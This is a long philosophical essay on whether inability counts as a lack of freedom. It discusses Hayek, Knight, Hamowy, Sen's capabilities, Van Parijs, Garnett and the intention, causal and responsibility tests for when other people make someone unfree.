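Knight (1967), in *Laissez Faire*, fiercely criticized Hayek's book, even though its notes cite him often, as Sato points out. He agreed that demanding power under the name of freedom is a common fallacy, and that it was absurd of Dewey and his fellow progressive J. R. Commons to treat the two as the same thing, if they really did. But he found it just as absurd to ignore the close connection between them. Knight saw freedom as an unobstructed opportunity to use power, and thought we must have some power "to give content to freedom". He wanted people to say "effective freedom" when they meant freedom together with the power to use it. In 1943 he had already suggested replacing "positive" and "negative" with "effective" and "formal", which he thought less misleading.

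Berlin could accept the point about content. He too asked what freedom is to those who cannot use it, and he answered that they have the same freedom, but it is less valuable to them because they lack the power to use it.

Knight also complained that Hayek did not recognise that unequal power over things confers power over persons, and this point is harder to accommodate. If I own a great deal and you own almost nothing, I can set the terms of our bargain without threatening you, and you may be unable to refuse. Sato quotes earlier statements of this point. In 1935 Knight wrote that economic freedom may in effect become slavery for someone with little power, because staying alive requires almost continuous control of some minimum of power. In 1941 he wrote that effective freedom in exchange requires power not too far below the other party's, so freedom for everyone implies some limit on inequality.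 He also thought that inequality tends to grow, since the wealthy are better placed to acquire more and can leave their wealth to their children.

If Knight is right, lacking the means to live can threaten a person's freedom even on a definition that counts only what other people do. Those who define freedom as a relation between people therefore have a reason to care about how much power each person has. It does not follow that the sick woman is unfree to leave her house, since her illness may put her at nobody's mercy.

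### The owner of the only spring

Hayek could answer Knight if he could say which bargains are coercive and which are merely unequal. When Hayek's book was new, Ronald Hamowy, a libertarian and then a fellow at the University of Chicago, argued that Hayek could not make this distinction. *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (Hamowy 1981) reprints that critique.

Hayek defines coercion as somebody manipulating my alternatives so that the least painful one for me serves his purposes instead of mine. This definition covers far too much, because anyone who offers me something on a condition is trying to do the same. So Hayek adds that the conditions a person sets for his services are not coercive as long as the services are not crucial to my existence or to preserving what I most value.

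Hayek's example of a harmless condition is a host who will invite me to his party only if I wear formal dress. Hamowy asks us to suppose that I care a great deal about my social standing, that missing the party would ruin it, and that my dinner jacket is at the cleaners. The host now threatens something I most value, which raises the question of whether he coerces me by asking for a dinner jacket. If he asked me to wash the silver and china instead, Hayek would have to call it coercion, even though it would still look like an ordinary agreement between two willing people.

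Hayek also gives an example of true coercion by a monopolist. People settle at an oasis expecting to always be able to buy water at a reasonable price, then find that one man owns the only spring and that they must do whatever he demands to survive. Hamowy asks what a reasonable price would be. If it is the competitive price, nobody can find it out without competition. He also asks whether the price becomes coercive at one dollar a gallon, at ten or at a thousand, and whether it would be coercive for the owner to ask only for the settlers' friendship.

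Then he supposes that the owner holds the spring sacred to his gods and refuses to sell at any price. The owner is not making the settlers serve his purposes, so on Hayek's definition he is not coercing them. But they will die of thirst, which is worse than paying too much.

Hamowy takes this to show that Hayek should have regarded the sale of water as a voluntary contract. But the example can also be used to argue against separating liberty from power. Hayek had said that the range of physical possibilities open to a person has "no direct relevance to freedom". Yet the spring owner differs from an ordinary shopkeeper only because the settlers have nowhere else to get water. Their lack of options makes a hard bargain coercive, so Hayek's own account makes liberty depend partly on power. Hamowy can avoid this, but only by saying that people who will accept any terms in order to drink are as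 free as anyone else who buys water.

Hamowy finds the opposite fault in Hayek's treatment of the state. Hayek held that we are not subject to another man's will when we obey general rules that apply to everybody, and that predictability removes most of the evil of taxation and conscription. Hamowy replied that a law enslaving every male citizen for two years would pass this test, and that conscription is such a law. Hayek's position on conscription is hard to reconcile with his view that the vagabond is freer than the conscript.

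### Letting evidence decide

Many of these disputes are heated because both sides expect the definition of liberty to settle what governments should do. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *Conceptions of Freedom*, to which Palmer was replying, David Schmidtz and Brennan deny that it can. They are friendly to markets, but they accept that the power to do as one chooses is a kind of liberty. Nobody stops Brennan or Bill Gates from owning a yacht, but only Gates can afford one, and "in that respect, he is more free". Brennan has since denied that this equates freedom with wealth. He and Schmidtz hold only that "liberty" covers several related things.

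They think Hayek's conclusion depends on an assumption he shares with his opponents, that government should promote liberty directly. A government that wants more commerce can hand out subsidies, or it can provide courts, secure property and let people trade. We can't learn which will work better from the definition of "commerce", and the same is true of "liberty". They imagine a world in which an evil demon keeps people from reaching any level of welfare their government guarantees. Anyone in that world who cared about welfare would want no guarantees. Real guarantees can fail because of corruption and unintended consequences, so we have to check how well they work.

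Brennan also denies that liberty is good by definition. In a list of the pair's claims on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he gives the example of an absolute monarch, whose freedom to do as he pleases is bad. If people thought of liberty this way, Hayek's first step would be much weaker, because a politician could not win an argument just by calling his policy liberating.

Schmidtz and Brennan expect the evidence to favour leaving people alone. They call negative liberty a "highly effective, if imperfect" way of promoting positive liberty, and suggest ways to test this, such as checking whether unemployment is lower where there are fewer restrictions on migration and fewer licensing rules. The mechanism they offer is that as people specialise and trade, each comes to depend less on any particular supplier. Hamowy's settlers, for instance, would be much safer if someone were free to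 dig a second well.

Two of the replies questioned how much the evidence could decide. Pettit said that research can show what is feasible but not what is desirable. John Christman, a philosopher at Penn State, agreed that definitions alone settle little, but he thought we could not tell whether a policy had increased liberty without first judging whether it was justified. He also asked why the inquiry should cover only governments and not powerful firms.

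*On the Promotion of Liberty* (2010), Pettit's reply in Cato Unbound, describes positive or effective liberty as negative liberty plus the capacity to act. Removing opposition therefore supplies, by definition, one of the two things that positive liberty requires. Whether people whom nobody obstructs also become healthier, richer and better educated is an empirical question. Answering it requires recording what people are able to do separately from what others prevent them from doing. Schmidtz and Brennan therefore still need a distinction much like the one Hobbes drew between the sick man and the prisoner, even though they use the word "liberty" on both sides of it.

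## The case for counting ability as freedom

Some philosophers and economists think that people want freedom for what it lets them do, and that someone who can't do a thing isn't free to do it, whatever the reason. They call both Hobbes's sick man and his prisoner unfree. One can agree with them and still keep Hobbes's distinction between the two by noting what is holding each of them back.

### Effective freedom before Berlin

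The case usually starts from Green's 1881 lecture. *Positive Liberty*, a libertarian article by Tibor Machan, quotes Green's definition of freedom as "a positive power or capacity of doing or enjoying something worth doing or enjoying". Green adds that it must be something we do or enjoy in common with others, and that each of us holds this power through the help and security they give us.

Green held that freedom requires the ability to do something worth doing. A man may be able to drink himself to death, but that isn't worth doing, so the ability is not part of freedom in Green's sense. Green also said that we should treat a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery as void, because he saw the freedom to do what one likes with what one owns as only a means to freeing everyone's powers equally.

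R. H. Tawney, an English economic historian and socialist, made ability part of liberty with fewer moral conditions. In *Liberty and Equality*, a chapter of his book *Equality* (1931), he wrote that "liberty implies the ability to act, not merely to resist", and that "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". His main example is an employee whose livelihood is at the mercy of an unaccountable superior. Tawney denied that this man has freedom, even if he owns everything from beer to motorbicycles. He also asked whether a miner who takes orders from a company is much freer than a teacher who takes them from a public bureaucracy.

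Tawney's employee is unfree because of what another person can do to him, so Tawney sounds more like Pettit than like Sen. Tawney's argument gives no reason to think the woman too ill to leave her house is unfree.

The American philosopher John Dewey identified freedom with power, though Knight was unsure whether he had. In *Liberty and Social Control*, Dewey (1935) treats "the liberty or effective power of an individual, group, or class" as one thing. He thought a person has this power only in relation to the power of others, just as water runs downhill only because of a difference in level. He inferred that demanding more power in one place means demanding less somewhere else, and that every system of liberties is also a system of restraints.

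If liberty is effective power, there can be more of it for everyone, and Dewey was wrong to treat it as a fixed quantity that people can only share out differently. A doctor who cures an ill woman gives her the power to go out, and her neighbours can still do everything they could do before. Property does limit other people's power, since my right to a field restrains everyone else from using it, and bargaining power often does too, but ability in general does not.

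### The same bicycle, two people

In *Equality of What*, a lecture on what egalitarians should want to equalise, Sen (1979) noted that people with the same goods can differ in what they are able to do, because their health, body size and climate differ. He concluded that we should look at what the goods enable each person to do.

Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as getting about or being well fed, her *functionings*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, her capability consists of her opportunities to achieve them. In Sen's standard example, a bicycle is a good, and riding it to work is a functioning.

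Suppose that Asha and Ben own identical bicycles and each work five miles away. Asha can ride there in half an hour. Ben has a spinal injury and cannot pedal, so his bicycle gets him nowhere. If we compare only their possessions, they are equal, but their capabilities differ. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen wrote the connection between goods and functionings roughly like this:

*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

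Here *x* is the bundle of goods a person has, and *c* converts the goods into their useful characteristics, so that a bicycle becomes a means of transport. The function *f* is one way the person can use those characteristics, and *b* is the resulting set of functionings. The person's capability is the set of every *b* she could reach by choosing among the bundles she can get and the ways she can use them. Asha and Ben have the same *x* and *c* but differ in which functions *f* are available to them.

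Anything that affects the available *f* is a *conversion factor*. Ben's injury is one, and a person's surroundings can contain others. If Asha lives in a town where the roads flood for half the year, or where men harass women who cycle, her bicycle may be of little more use to her than Ben's is to him. Sen also noticed that an illness can both reduce what a person can earn and leave her needing more money than other people to reach the same functionings.

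A person's capability depends on what she could do, including the things she chooses not to do. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Sen would say they have the same functioning but very different freedom.

We can also combine the two cases in Sen's park example, from the address in The New York Review of Books, by imagining a man who cannot walk and has thugs waiting for him. If the police clear the park, his negative freedom increases, but he still can't cross it. If someone gives him a wheelchair but the thugs stay, he can't cross it safely. He needs both the wheelchair and the police, which is why Sen thinks a government that looks only at negative freedom will miss something that matters.

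### How much to include

Other philosophers draw the boundary of freedom in slightly different places. In one of the simplest versions, Lawrence Crocker's *Positive Liberty* (1980), a person's liberty depends on the alternatives open to her, and an incapacity can close an alternative just as a law can. Brookes's Durham law thesis, *On Freedom and Constraints* (2024), places Crocker first among the opponents of the usual negative view of inability.

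Van Parijs has a broader ideal, which he calls *real freedom*. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995) he holds that a free society meets three conditions:

1. Security: there is a well-enforced structure of rights.
2. Self-ownership: under this structure, each person owns herself.
3. Opportunity: each person has the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do.

A society that meets only the first two conditions gives its members formal freedom. The third makes their freedom real, and this is where a lack of ability or means matters. Since one person's opportunities can come at the expense of another's, Van Parijs gives priority to whoever has the fewest. The worst-off person should have at least as much opportunity as the worst-off person would have under any other feasible arrangement. He thinks the best way to achieve this is to pay everyone an unconditional income. But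 because of the second condition, a slave does not have real freedom, however well fed and highly skilled he is.

When G. A. Cohen, a left-wing critic of libertarianism, argued that a lack of money is a lack of freedom, he let his opponents assume that mere inability is not a lack of freedom. He didn't share that assumption, but he thought he could win the argument without disputing it. An addendum in his posthumous collection *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (2011) discusses the relation between freedom and ability.

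*Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett 2007) holds that a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it were she to try. Garnett calls accounts of this kind "agential" because they assess liberty from the point of view of someone who wants to act successfully. On this account, ignorance limits liberty just as weakness does. Suppose a prisoner's cell has a combination lock. She can press any keys she likes, including the right seven in the right order, but she doesn't know the combination. If she tried to open the door she would fail, so she is not at liberty to open it, which is surely the right verdict about someone locked in a cell.

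Garnett's formula is close to the simple definition of ability, so Lehrer's red candy example is a problem for it too. Garnett says his preferred wording is slightly different. He also leaves open whether terrible consequences reduce a person's liberty, so the formula alone doesn't settle whether the robber who demands "your money or your life" makes his victim less free.

In *Freedom as Non-Constraint*, Rainbolt (2024) recognises unfreedom where a person is unable to do something, where it is difficult for her to do it, and where somebody dominates her, as Woodard (2025) explains in a review with the same title. Natural constraints count as well as human ones. Rainbolt can therefore say that the robber reduces his victim's freedom, provided that the threat makes it difficult to keep the money, and that the neighbour who holds a spare key reduces the woman's freedom. But the woman is able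 to go out, so by including her Rainbolt gives up the simple idea that freedom is ability. He still has to explain what these different sources of unfreedom have in common.

### Free to do what one cannot do

Why should anyone accept a definition this wide? Perhaps the most common argument is that the alternative is absurd:

1. If a person is free to do something, then she can do it if she tries.
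2. A person who lacks the ability cannot do it even if she tries.
3. So a person who lacks the ability is not free to do it.

Garnett writes that no non-philosopher he knows would say that a man born without legs is at liberty to get up and dance the bolero. He admits that the people he knows may be unusual, and he thinks ordinary usage is too varied to settle the question. He adds that Berlin was wrong to say that by "liberty" the classical English philosophers meant only the absence of interference, since Hume, like Locke, defined it as a power to act or not to act as one wills.

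But it isn't always absurd to tell people that they are free to do what they can't do. Suppose that a prisoner is in the prison hospital with two broken legs on the day his sentence ends, and a guard tells him that he is free to go. The guard has told him something true and important, which will make a difference as soon as a friend arrives with a stretcher. MacCallum would say that the guard means free from the prison. Premise 1 is true only if "free" means free from every obstacle, and the classical liberal denies that it has to mean this.

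The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because being *not free* to leave is different from being *unfree* to leave in the sense that gives the ill woman a complaint. Skinner said that the blind man is neither free nor unfree to read, and Matthew Kramer ties freedom to ability without counting every inability as unfreedom. Either of them could accept step 3.

### Nobody can fly

Helvétius thought that being unable to fly like an eagle is not a lack of freedom. If step 3 is right, nobody is free to fly unaided, breathe under water or live for a thousand years. Does this refute the view that freedom is ability?

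An ability theorist can agree that we aren't free to do things no human can do, such as fly, without accepting the suggestion that we are all oppressed, which sounds ridiculous. He can say that freedom comes in degrees and that the question is how much of it each person has. Our inability to fly makes no difference when we compare people, because flying adds nothing to anyone's total.

This reply requires some way of counting freedoms. Berlin warned that possibilities of action are not separate things like apples, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that we can make any set of liberties as numerous as we like by describing them more finely. If I can raise my arm, I can raise it by twenty centimetres, or ten, or five, and so on without end. If I score a goal, I may also be winning the match and cheering up the fans. If each description counts as a separate freedom, everyone might turn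 out to be infinitely free.

Garnett thinks liberals cannot avoid counting opportunities, even if they don't care about anyone's total freedom. Suppose a government lets people assemble only for five minutes a year on top of a mountain. They have a freedom to assemble, but nobody would say they have freedom of assembly, which requires enough different opportunities to assemble. Rawls replaced the aim of the most extensive total liberty with a list of particular liberties, but Garnett points out that most of these also require enough different opportunities.

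He then argues that only an ability theorist can do the counting:

- No human being can control the path of every particle in her arm. If she tried to make a movement specified in that much detail, she would fail, so she is not at liberty to make it. We can stop at the most precise actions that she is able to perform.
- I might happen to score at the exact moment when an asteroid hits Alpha Centauri, but I couldn't set out to do so, because I know nothing about the asteroid. My ignorance keeps this description of my goal from adding another liberty to the list.
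- Ignorance also limits how many of the consequences of an action we should include. The man who shoots an archduke may start a world war, but if he could not have foreseen the war, he was not at liberty to start one.

Garnett says that anyone who thinks only other people can limit freedom can't use these answers, because nobody else is to blame for my clumsiness or my ignorance of astronomy.

Garnett's approach also makes the arithmetic simpler. Steiner, Carter and Kramer measure a person's freedom as a fraction, F/(F + U), where F is the extent of her freedom and U the extent of her unfreedom. They need U because of cases like nuclear power. Before anyone invented it, nobody was stopping people from building reactors in their gardens, but now the law does, so on their view the invention made people unfree in a new way. For Garnett, inability counts as unfreedom, and every finite person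 is unable to do infinitely many things, so the number of her unfreedoms never changes and we can ignore U and count only F.

This argument shows that ability has to come into the counting somewhere. I doubt it shows more, because Berlin had already restricted negative liberty to what a person could *otherwise* do. His followers can use Garnett's reasoning to draw up a finite list of the things a person could do if nobody interfered, and then ask how many of them other people have closed off. Dancing the bolero is not on the legless man's list, because he couldn't do it even if nobody interfered, so his inability to dance it doesn't reduce his liberty.

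But this version also has trouble with illness. Suppose a prisoner could do a hundred things if the guards let him, and they let him do ten. Then he falls ill and could do only five things even outside prison, all of which he can do in his cell. Measured as a fraction, his freedom has risen from a tenth to the whole. Berlin's followers can reply that the guards still restrict him because they would stop him if he recovered, but this reply counts things he is unable to do. Or Berlin's followers can drop the fraction and say that he has gone from ten freedoms to five. They would then agree with Garnett that illness can leave a person with less freedom, even if they refuse to call the illness a source of unfreedom.

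Garnett's way of counting liberty also has strange results. He accepts that the more precisely a person controls her body, the more liberty she has. A watchmaker in a cell, who can make thousands of tiny movements that other people can't, might then have more liberty than a clumsy man who can go where he likes. To avoid this, we would have to give some liberties more weight than others, and Garnett sets aside the question of how. Rainbolt also treats freedom as a matter of degree but thinks there are limits to how precisely we can measure it.

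One could try to avoid counting by saying that people are unfree only when they lack an ability that human beings normally have, but this makes a person's freedom depend on how everyone else is doing. The proposal is close to how most of us talk, since the man who can't walk would be unfree to cross the park and nobody would be unfree to fly. It also fits Green's remark that lack of schooling cripples a person "in modern society", since illiteracy was no great handicap where hardly anyone could read. But suppose that five people in a village of a hundred are blind, and then an epidemic blinds the other ninety-five. Sight is no longer normal there, so the original five have stopped being unfree to read, although nothing has improved for them. Using the whole species as the standard would have the same result if the epidemic were large enough.

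Van Parijs offers a better standard, which is what a society could feasibly give people. No tax or law could give anyone wings, so a society is no less free because its members lack them. But a society could give a man a wheelchair, and a free society would do so if he had fewer opportunities than anyone else. This standard depends on what other people could do about an inability, as did the question about the neighbour who left the snowdrift where it was. Anyone who uses it to decide which inabilities make people unfree is therefore again defining freedom partly by other people's conduct.

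### What people lose when they lose an ability

A different argument starts from the reasons for wanting freedom:

1. Freedom is valuable because it lets people choose and lead lives that they have reason to value.
2. Losing an ability can deprive a person of this just as much as interference can.
3. If two losses deprive a person of what makes freedom valuable, then both are losses of freedom.
4. So losing an ability can be a loss of freedom.

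The first premise is close to Sen's view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he thinks it matters morally whether people can achieve the kind of lives they "have reason to value".

The third premise is the weak one. A bridge and a boat are both valuable for crossing a river, and losing either may leave me stuck on the wrong bank, but that doesn't make a boat a kind of bridge. Berlin could say that we likewise need both non-interference and ability to live as we want, but that this doesn't make them the same good. An ability theorist will answer that "freedom" always meant being able to get across, but that is a claim about the word, not about the value of ability.

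The second premise also has a problem. Sen admits that there is something especially bad about the thugs, so someone they keep out of the park seems to lose something that the disabled man does not. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, gives a reason to agree. If a mugger threatens to stab me, I am free to hand over my wallet, but I do not hand it over *freely*. Being uncoerced is a good in its own right that we can't measure just by listing the actions open to me.

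Ability theorists can accept this and say that the extra loss is an injustice or an insult, not a further loss of freedom. *Gruesome Freedom*, a paper on the moral limits of non-constraint, observes that freedom as non-interference combines two commitments, that freedom is the absence of constraint and that what people do to each other differs from what merely happens to them. Sen in effect separates these, using the word "freedom" for the absence of constraint and treating the wrong that the thugs do as a different kind of harm. This separation loses nothing as long as that wrong is still counted.

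One objection to the argument from value is that it turns freedom into welfare. Sen has a good answer in the fasting case, because two people can be equally badly off while only one of them had a choice. Cohen's example of feeding a baby is harder to answer. The baby is better off and has achieved a functioning, but it can't choose anything and doesn't exercise an ability in being fed, so it is odd to say that it has become freer. If we count every good "being" as something a person is free to have, then some of what we call freedom is just welfare. Sen can avoid this by counting only what people can bring about or refuse, but that leaves out many of the benefits of public health.

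Premise 1 also affects whether being unable to fly counts as a lack of freedom. If freedom covers only what we have *reason to value*, then most impossible feats don't count, because nobody's life is worse for lacking them. But harmless, silly acts may not count either. Suppose the government forbids people to stand on their heads in the bath. Few of us have any reason to value doing this, but the ban clearly makes us less free. Van Parijs can say so, since he counts whatever a person *might* want to do. But he must then count flying as well, and rely on feasibility to keep it from mattering.

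### Whether the line is arbitrary

The last argument is an attack on the other side:

1. Anyone who says that one obstacle makes a person unfree, and that another equally effective obstacle does not, needs a reason that has to do with freedom.
2. Where an obstacle came from makes no difference to what the person can do.
3. So its source is no reason to leave it out.
4. Leaving out natural obstacles and missing means also suits people who are healthy and well off, since all they need is for others to leave them alone.

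Machan, who is on the other side, lists the worry in step 4 among the questions that divide the two camps.

Step 3 follows only if freedom depends solely on what the person can do, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Stanley Benn thought that we use the word "freedom" mainly to express grievances and claim rights. On his view, it makes sense to ask what justifies a restriction only if somebody could have acted differently, so a landslide cannot make us unfree. Garnett agrees that we use the word in this way, but points out that Benn needs this to be the *only* proper use and has no argument for that.

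A related worry is that if we call every obstacle a constraint on freedom, we can no longer distinguish natural obstacles from those people create. Kristján Kristjánsson, who defends the negative view, compares this to calling both cars and bicycles "cars". Garnett thinks it is more like using "car" for both sports cars and family cars. Obstacles that other people create are one kind of obstacle to action, and we can still discuss them separately. I think Garnett is right, and for the same reason Hobbes's distinction can survive the wider definition.

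Someone might accept the wide sense of liberty for some purposes but deny that it is *political* liberty. Garnett replies that we can't find out what matters in politics by analysing the word "political". Anyone who thinks natural limits on what disabled people can do are politically irrelevant has to argue for that. He notes that political theorists who care about utility don't consider only the utility that other people cause.

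Step 4 is less persuasive. A definition can suit the rich and still be correct, and distinguishing liberty from ability doesn't have to favour them. Berlin treated poverty like a natural disability, which takes away ability and not liberty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many other negative theorists disagree, because a shopkeeper will stop a person who tries to leave with a jacket she hasn't paid for. If they are right, the poor can complain of unfreedom without any change to the definition. It still excludes people who are stopped only by their bodies or surroundings, and some of them are rich.

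This argument also makes it harder to deal with the case of flying by appealing to normal abilities. If it is arbitrary to separate the woman's illness from a locked door, because both keep her indoors, it seems just as arbitrary to separate her illness from our lack of wings, because both leave a person unable to do something. Garnett and Van Parijs avoid the inconsistency by treating her illness and our lack of wings alike. They can say that nobody is free to fly and that no one needs to do anything about it.

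## Whether only obstacles made by other people restrict freedom

Those who reject freedom as ability usually say that only other people can make somebody unfree, so neither an illness nor our lack of wings counts. But other people get in our way all the time, often by accident and sometimes without ever finding out. What must somebody have done before we can say that he has made another person unfree? Philosophers have proposed three main tests:

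- He meant to prevent her from acting. Hayek uses this *intention test*, and so does Berlin in some passages.
- He did something that caused the obstacle, whatever he meant by it. Oppenheim, Steiner and Kramer defend versions of this *causal test*.
- He is morally responsible for the obstacle, which roughly means that we can fairly ask him to justify it. David Miller, Kristjánsson and Ronen Shnayderman defend versions of this *responsibility test*.

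### Six closed doors

Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, tried out the tests on six stories about a person stuck in a room in his 1983 article *Constraints on Freedom*. Oppenheim replied two years later, and Brookes reports both men's verdicts. The table's causation column follows Oppenheim, the responsibility column follows Miller, and the intention column shows what the intention test implies.

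| What happened | Intention | Causation | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows she is inside pushes the door shut to confine her | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Someone walking down the corridor closes the door without checking the room | Not unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| The wind blows the door shut, and the caretaker who should check the rooms at seven is away on a private errand | Not unfree | Not unfree | Unfree |
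| The wind blows the door shut, and at half past six a busy passer-by, who knows about the caretaker's round, ignores her call | Not unfree | Not unfree | Not unfree |
| The caretaker looks round the room, misses her because she is hiding in a cupboard, and closes the door | Not unfree | Unfree | Not unfree |
| The wind blows the door shut, nobody has the job of checking, and nobody is within earshot | Not unfree | Not unfree | Not unfree |

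Oppenheim counts every case in which a person closed the door as a restriction of freedom, so he treats the careless man in the corridor and the careful caretaker alike. Miller counts only the first, because the man was negligent, while the caretaker did everything we could reasonably expect. Miller also counts the case of the caretaker who went off on an errand, although he never touched the door, because checking the room was his job. Oppenheim does not, because the wind shut the woman in and the caretaker only failed to let her out.

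The passer-by leaves her there too, and he has heard her calling. Miller does not hold him responsible, presumably because he can expect the caretaker to come in half an hour. He would be much harder to excuse if he knew nobody was coming.

### Malice, accident and indifference

Hayek thought that an obstacle nobody meant to create takes away no more freedom than a natural disaster does. Berlin wrote of "deliberate interference" and quoted Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". But on the same page he seems to require only that other people's actions caused the obstacle, so he may not have had a settled view.

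The philosopher Patrick Day defended the intention test by asking how victims react. In his example, an employer locks up his premises and goes home, forgetting that his secretary is working late. In the morning he is mortified and offers to make it up to her, and she forgives him. If he had instead locked her in on purpose because he thought she had been slacking, she would be furious and threaten to report him. Day concluded that the employer violated her liberty only in the second case.

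Miller replied that anger does not always depend on intention. He compared a law meant to keep him in the country with a law requiring him to repay the cost of his training, which he could do only by staying. He might be angrier with legislators who had failed to see the second law's effect than with legislators who passed the first out of sincere conviction. In any case, the secretary's anger is evidence of how badly her employer treated her, but he was the reason she spent the night in the office whether or not he intended it.

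Kramer objects to the intention test more directly. Suppose a man locks a room to confine one person, not knowing that someone else is also inside. Under the test, he has made only the first person unfree, although both are locked in.

The intention test also has trouble with harms that people foresee but don't intend. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, imagines someone who shoots down an aeroplane because he enjoys watching it light up in the sky. He would prefer not to hurt the passengers but accepts that he will, and they survive with serious disabilities. If we distinguish intending a harm from foreseeing it, he did not intend to disable them, so on the intention test he has not made them unfree to walk.

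Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, uses Berlin's own reasoning to argue against the intention test. He agrees with Berlin that people who restrict us on purpose show ill will and so treat us with disrespect, but he argues that people who restrict us out of indifference are disrespectful too. Suppose that a dictator floods a valley to make a lake for his palace and cuts several villages off from the road. He has nothing against the villagers and did not mean to trap them, but he never thought they mattered enough to ask about. If disrespect is the reason that obstacles made by people restrict freedom and natural ones don't, then the lake seems to restrict the villagers' freedom too.

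Hindriks therefore prefers the responsibility test. He also rejects an argument by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, who think the intention test gains support from Berlin's observation that people should not become freer just by changing their preferences.

A defender of the intention test might answer that the dictator has treated the villagers badly without trying to control them. Pettit draws a similar line in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He says a hindrance *invades* a choice when someone uses it to impose his will on the person choosing. It *vitiates* a choice when it takes away the means or opportunity to choose without imposing anyone's will, as an illness or accident does. Both leave a person less able to choose, but only invasion subjects her to someone else, which republicans consider worse. The lake seems only to vitiate the villagers' choices, but Pettit would still not call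 them free, because they would live under the dictator's unchecked power even without the lake.

*Gruesome Freedom* argues that such theories are meant to serve two separate concerns, having a wide range of options and having other people's respect, and that counting interferences serves neither well. This argument has some merit. The careless man in the corridor closes off nearly all of the woman's options while showing her very little disrespect, whereas a neighbour who sneers at her every morning is much more disrespectful but doesn't limit her options at all.

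### How far back causes go

The causal test avoids questions about anyone's state of mind. Kramer's version has two conditions. A person is unfree to do something if and only if:

1. other people's actions, or their readiness to act, directly or indirectly prevent her from doing it, whether or not she tries, and
2. she would be able to do it if they did not.

To find out whether other people's actions prevent her, Kramer asks whether she would still be unable to act *but for* what they did.

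This question applies to groups as well as to individuals. Suppose a woman is in a room and three men lean against the door, which any two of them could hold shut. The door would stay shut if any one of them walked away, so no single man makes the difference to whether she can get out. Schmidt takes a more abstract version of this case from Matthew Braham and concludes that any good account must allow that several people can impose an obstacle together.

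A more serious difficulty is that almost everything is partly caused by something somebody did. Miller imagined a man who throws away an apple seed. Many years later the seed has grown into a tree, which sets off a rockfall that traps somebody in a cave. Miller thought it ludicrous to say that the man had made the person in the cave unfree, but Kramer accepts that he did. Shnayderman points out that if I cut myself while making a salad, the injury is partly due to whoever made the knife. In Schmidt's example, a street lamp deflects a falling leaf so that it lands under a woman's foot, and she slips and breaks her ankle. On the causal test, the people who put up the lamp have made her unfree to play tennis.

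The same reasoning casts doubt on the standard example of a mere inability, a woman who is too ill to leave her house. If she caught her illness from a man who sat beside her on a bus, she could go out now had he sat elsewhere. By this reasoning he has made her unfree, while another woman with the same symptoms from a faulty gene is merely unable to go out.

Oppenheim tried to reduce the problem by saying that the longer the chain of causes between an action and an inability, the less the action affects social freedom. But length is a poor guide. A soldier who buries a landmine that maims a farmer fifty years later has surely affected the farmer's freedom more than the builders of the lamp affected the tennis player's, even though the lamp took effect in a second.

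Schmidt adds that the causal test would make many unfreedoms impossible to discover, since we might have to trace causes back through ancient history. This need not trouble Kramer, because a fact can be hard to discover and still be a fact. But he cannot easily explain why we should care whether an obstacle exists because somebody once threw away an apple seed.

### Asking for a justification

Miller's test is meant to exclude the case of the apple seed and include that of the negligent caretaker. He thinks that calling a person unfree implies that an obstacle in her way needs a justification and that one or more people are morally responsible for it.

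Someone can be responsible for an obstacle without being to blame for it. A jailer who locks up a guilty man after a fair trial is responsible for the locked door but may have an excellent justification for locking it. The prisoner is still unfree, though in Miller's terms not *unjustifiably* unfree. Miller therefore disagrees with libertarians who say that interference takes away no liberty when the person interfering has a right to do it.

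According to Schmidt, Miller holds that a person is responsible for an obstacle when he imposed it intentionally or negligently, or had an obligation to remove it, even if a weightier obligation overrode that one. Kristjánsson found this unsatisfactory and proposed that a person is responsible when there is an objective and at least minimally plausible reason why we could have expected him to remove the obstacle. Shnayderman proposed instead that a person is responsible when he is a suitable target for praise or blame for creating the obstacle. Brookes complains that each new version has added contestable terms to handle cases that defeated the last one.

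### The neighbour and the snow

Under Miller's test, a person can make someone unfree by doing nothing, as the caretaker on his errand does. Oppenheim, Steiner, Kramer and Shnayderman hold that the neighbour who could easily clear the snowdrift outside the woman's door does not make her unfree by leaving it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller, Kristjánsson and John Christman think that at least some such omissions do make people unfree. The two sides are not the same as in the dispute over tests. Shnayderman accepts the responsibility test but counts only actions as restricting freedom, while William Connolly, according to Huseynli, accepts a causal test and counts omissions too.

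Kramer fears that if we count omissions as restrictions on freedom, there is no way to stop. If humanity could send anybody to Mars by devoting enough resources to it, then everybody is unfree to go to Mars because of what the rest of us are failing to do. He also thinks that working out which inabilities people could have removed would take far too much speculation.

Shnayderman asks us to imagine a man alone on a desert island who is close to starving because he can't climb the coconut trees. A second man arrives who can climb them but refuses to. Shnayderman says this refusal cannot turn the first man's inability into an unfreedom, because it changes neither his body nor the trees.

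That is true, but since the newcomer arrived, whether the hungry man eats depends on another person's decision, much as the settlers at the oasis depended on the man who owned the only spring. The difference is that the owner would stop anyone who tried to take water, whereas the climber is not stopping anyone. Anyone who thinks this difference decides the matter will agree with Shnayderman.

Schmidt gives an example on the other side. A boy is exploring a cave beside a busy street when a small rock rolls across the entrance and traps him. The passers-by can see and hear him, and they know that any of them could free him by stepping on a button in the pavement. No one does, and he stays there for weeks. It seems natural to say that they are keeping him in the cave.

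Defenders of the actions-only view can say that the passers-by wronged the boy monstrously without making him unfree. But even if protecting liberty is the state's first task, on this view that task gives it no reason to order anyone to step on the button. Morriss illustrates this with a story in which a farmer finds a man trapped in a cave by a boulder and asks how the boulder got there. When he learns that it fell by itself, the farmer explains that he has been reading Kramer and cares about preventing unfreedom, not mere inability, and he walks off.

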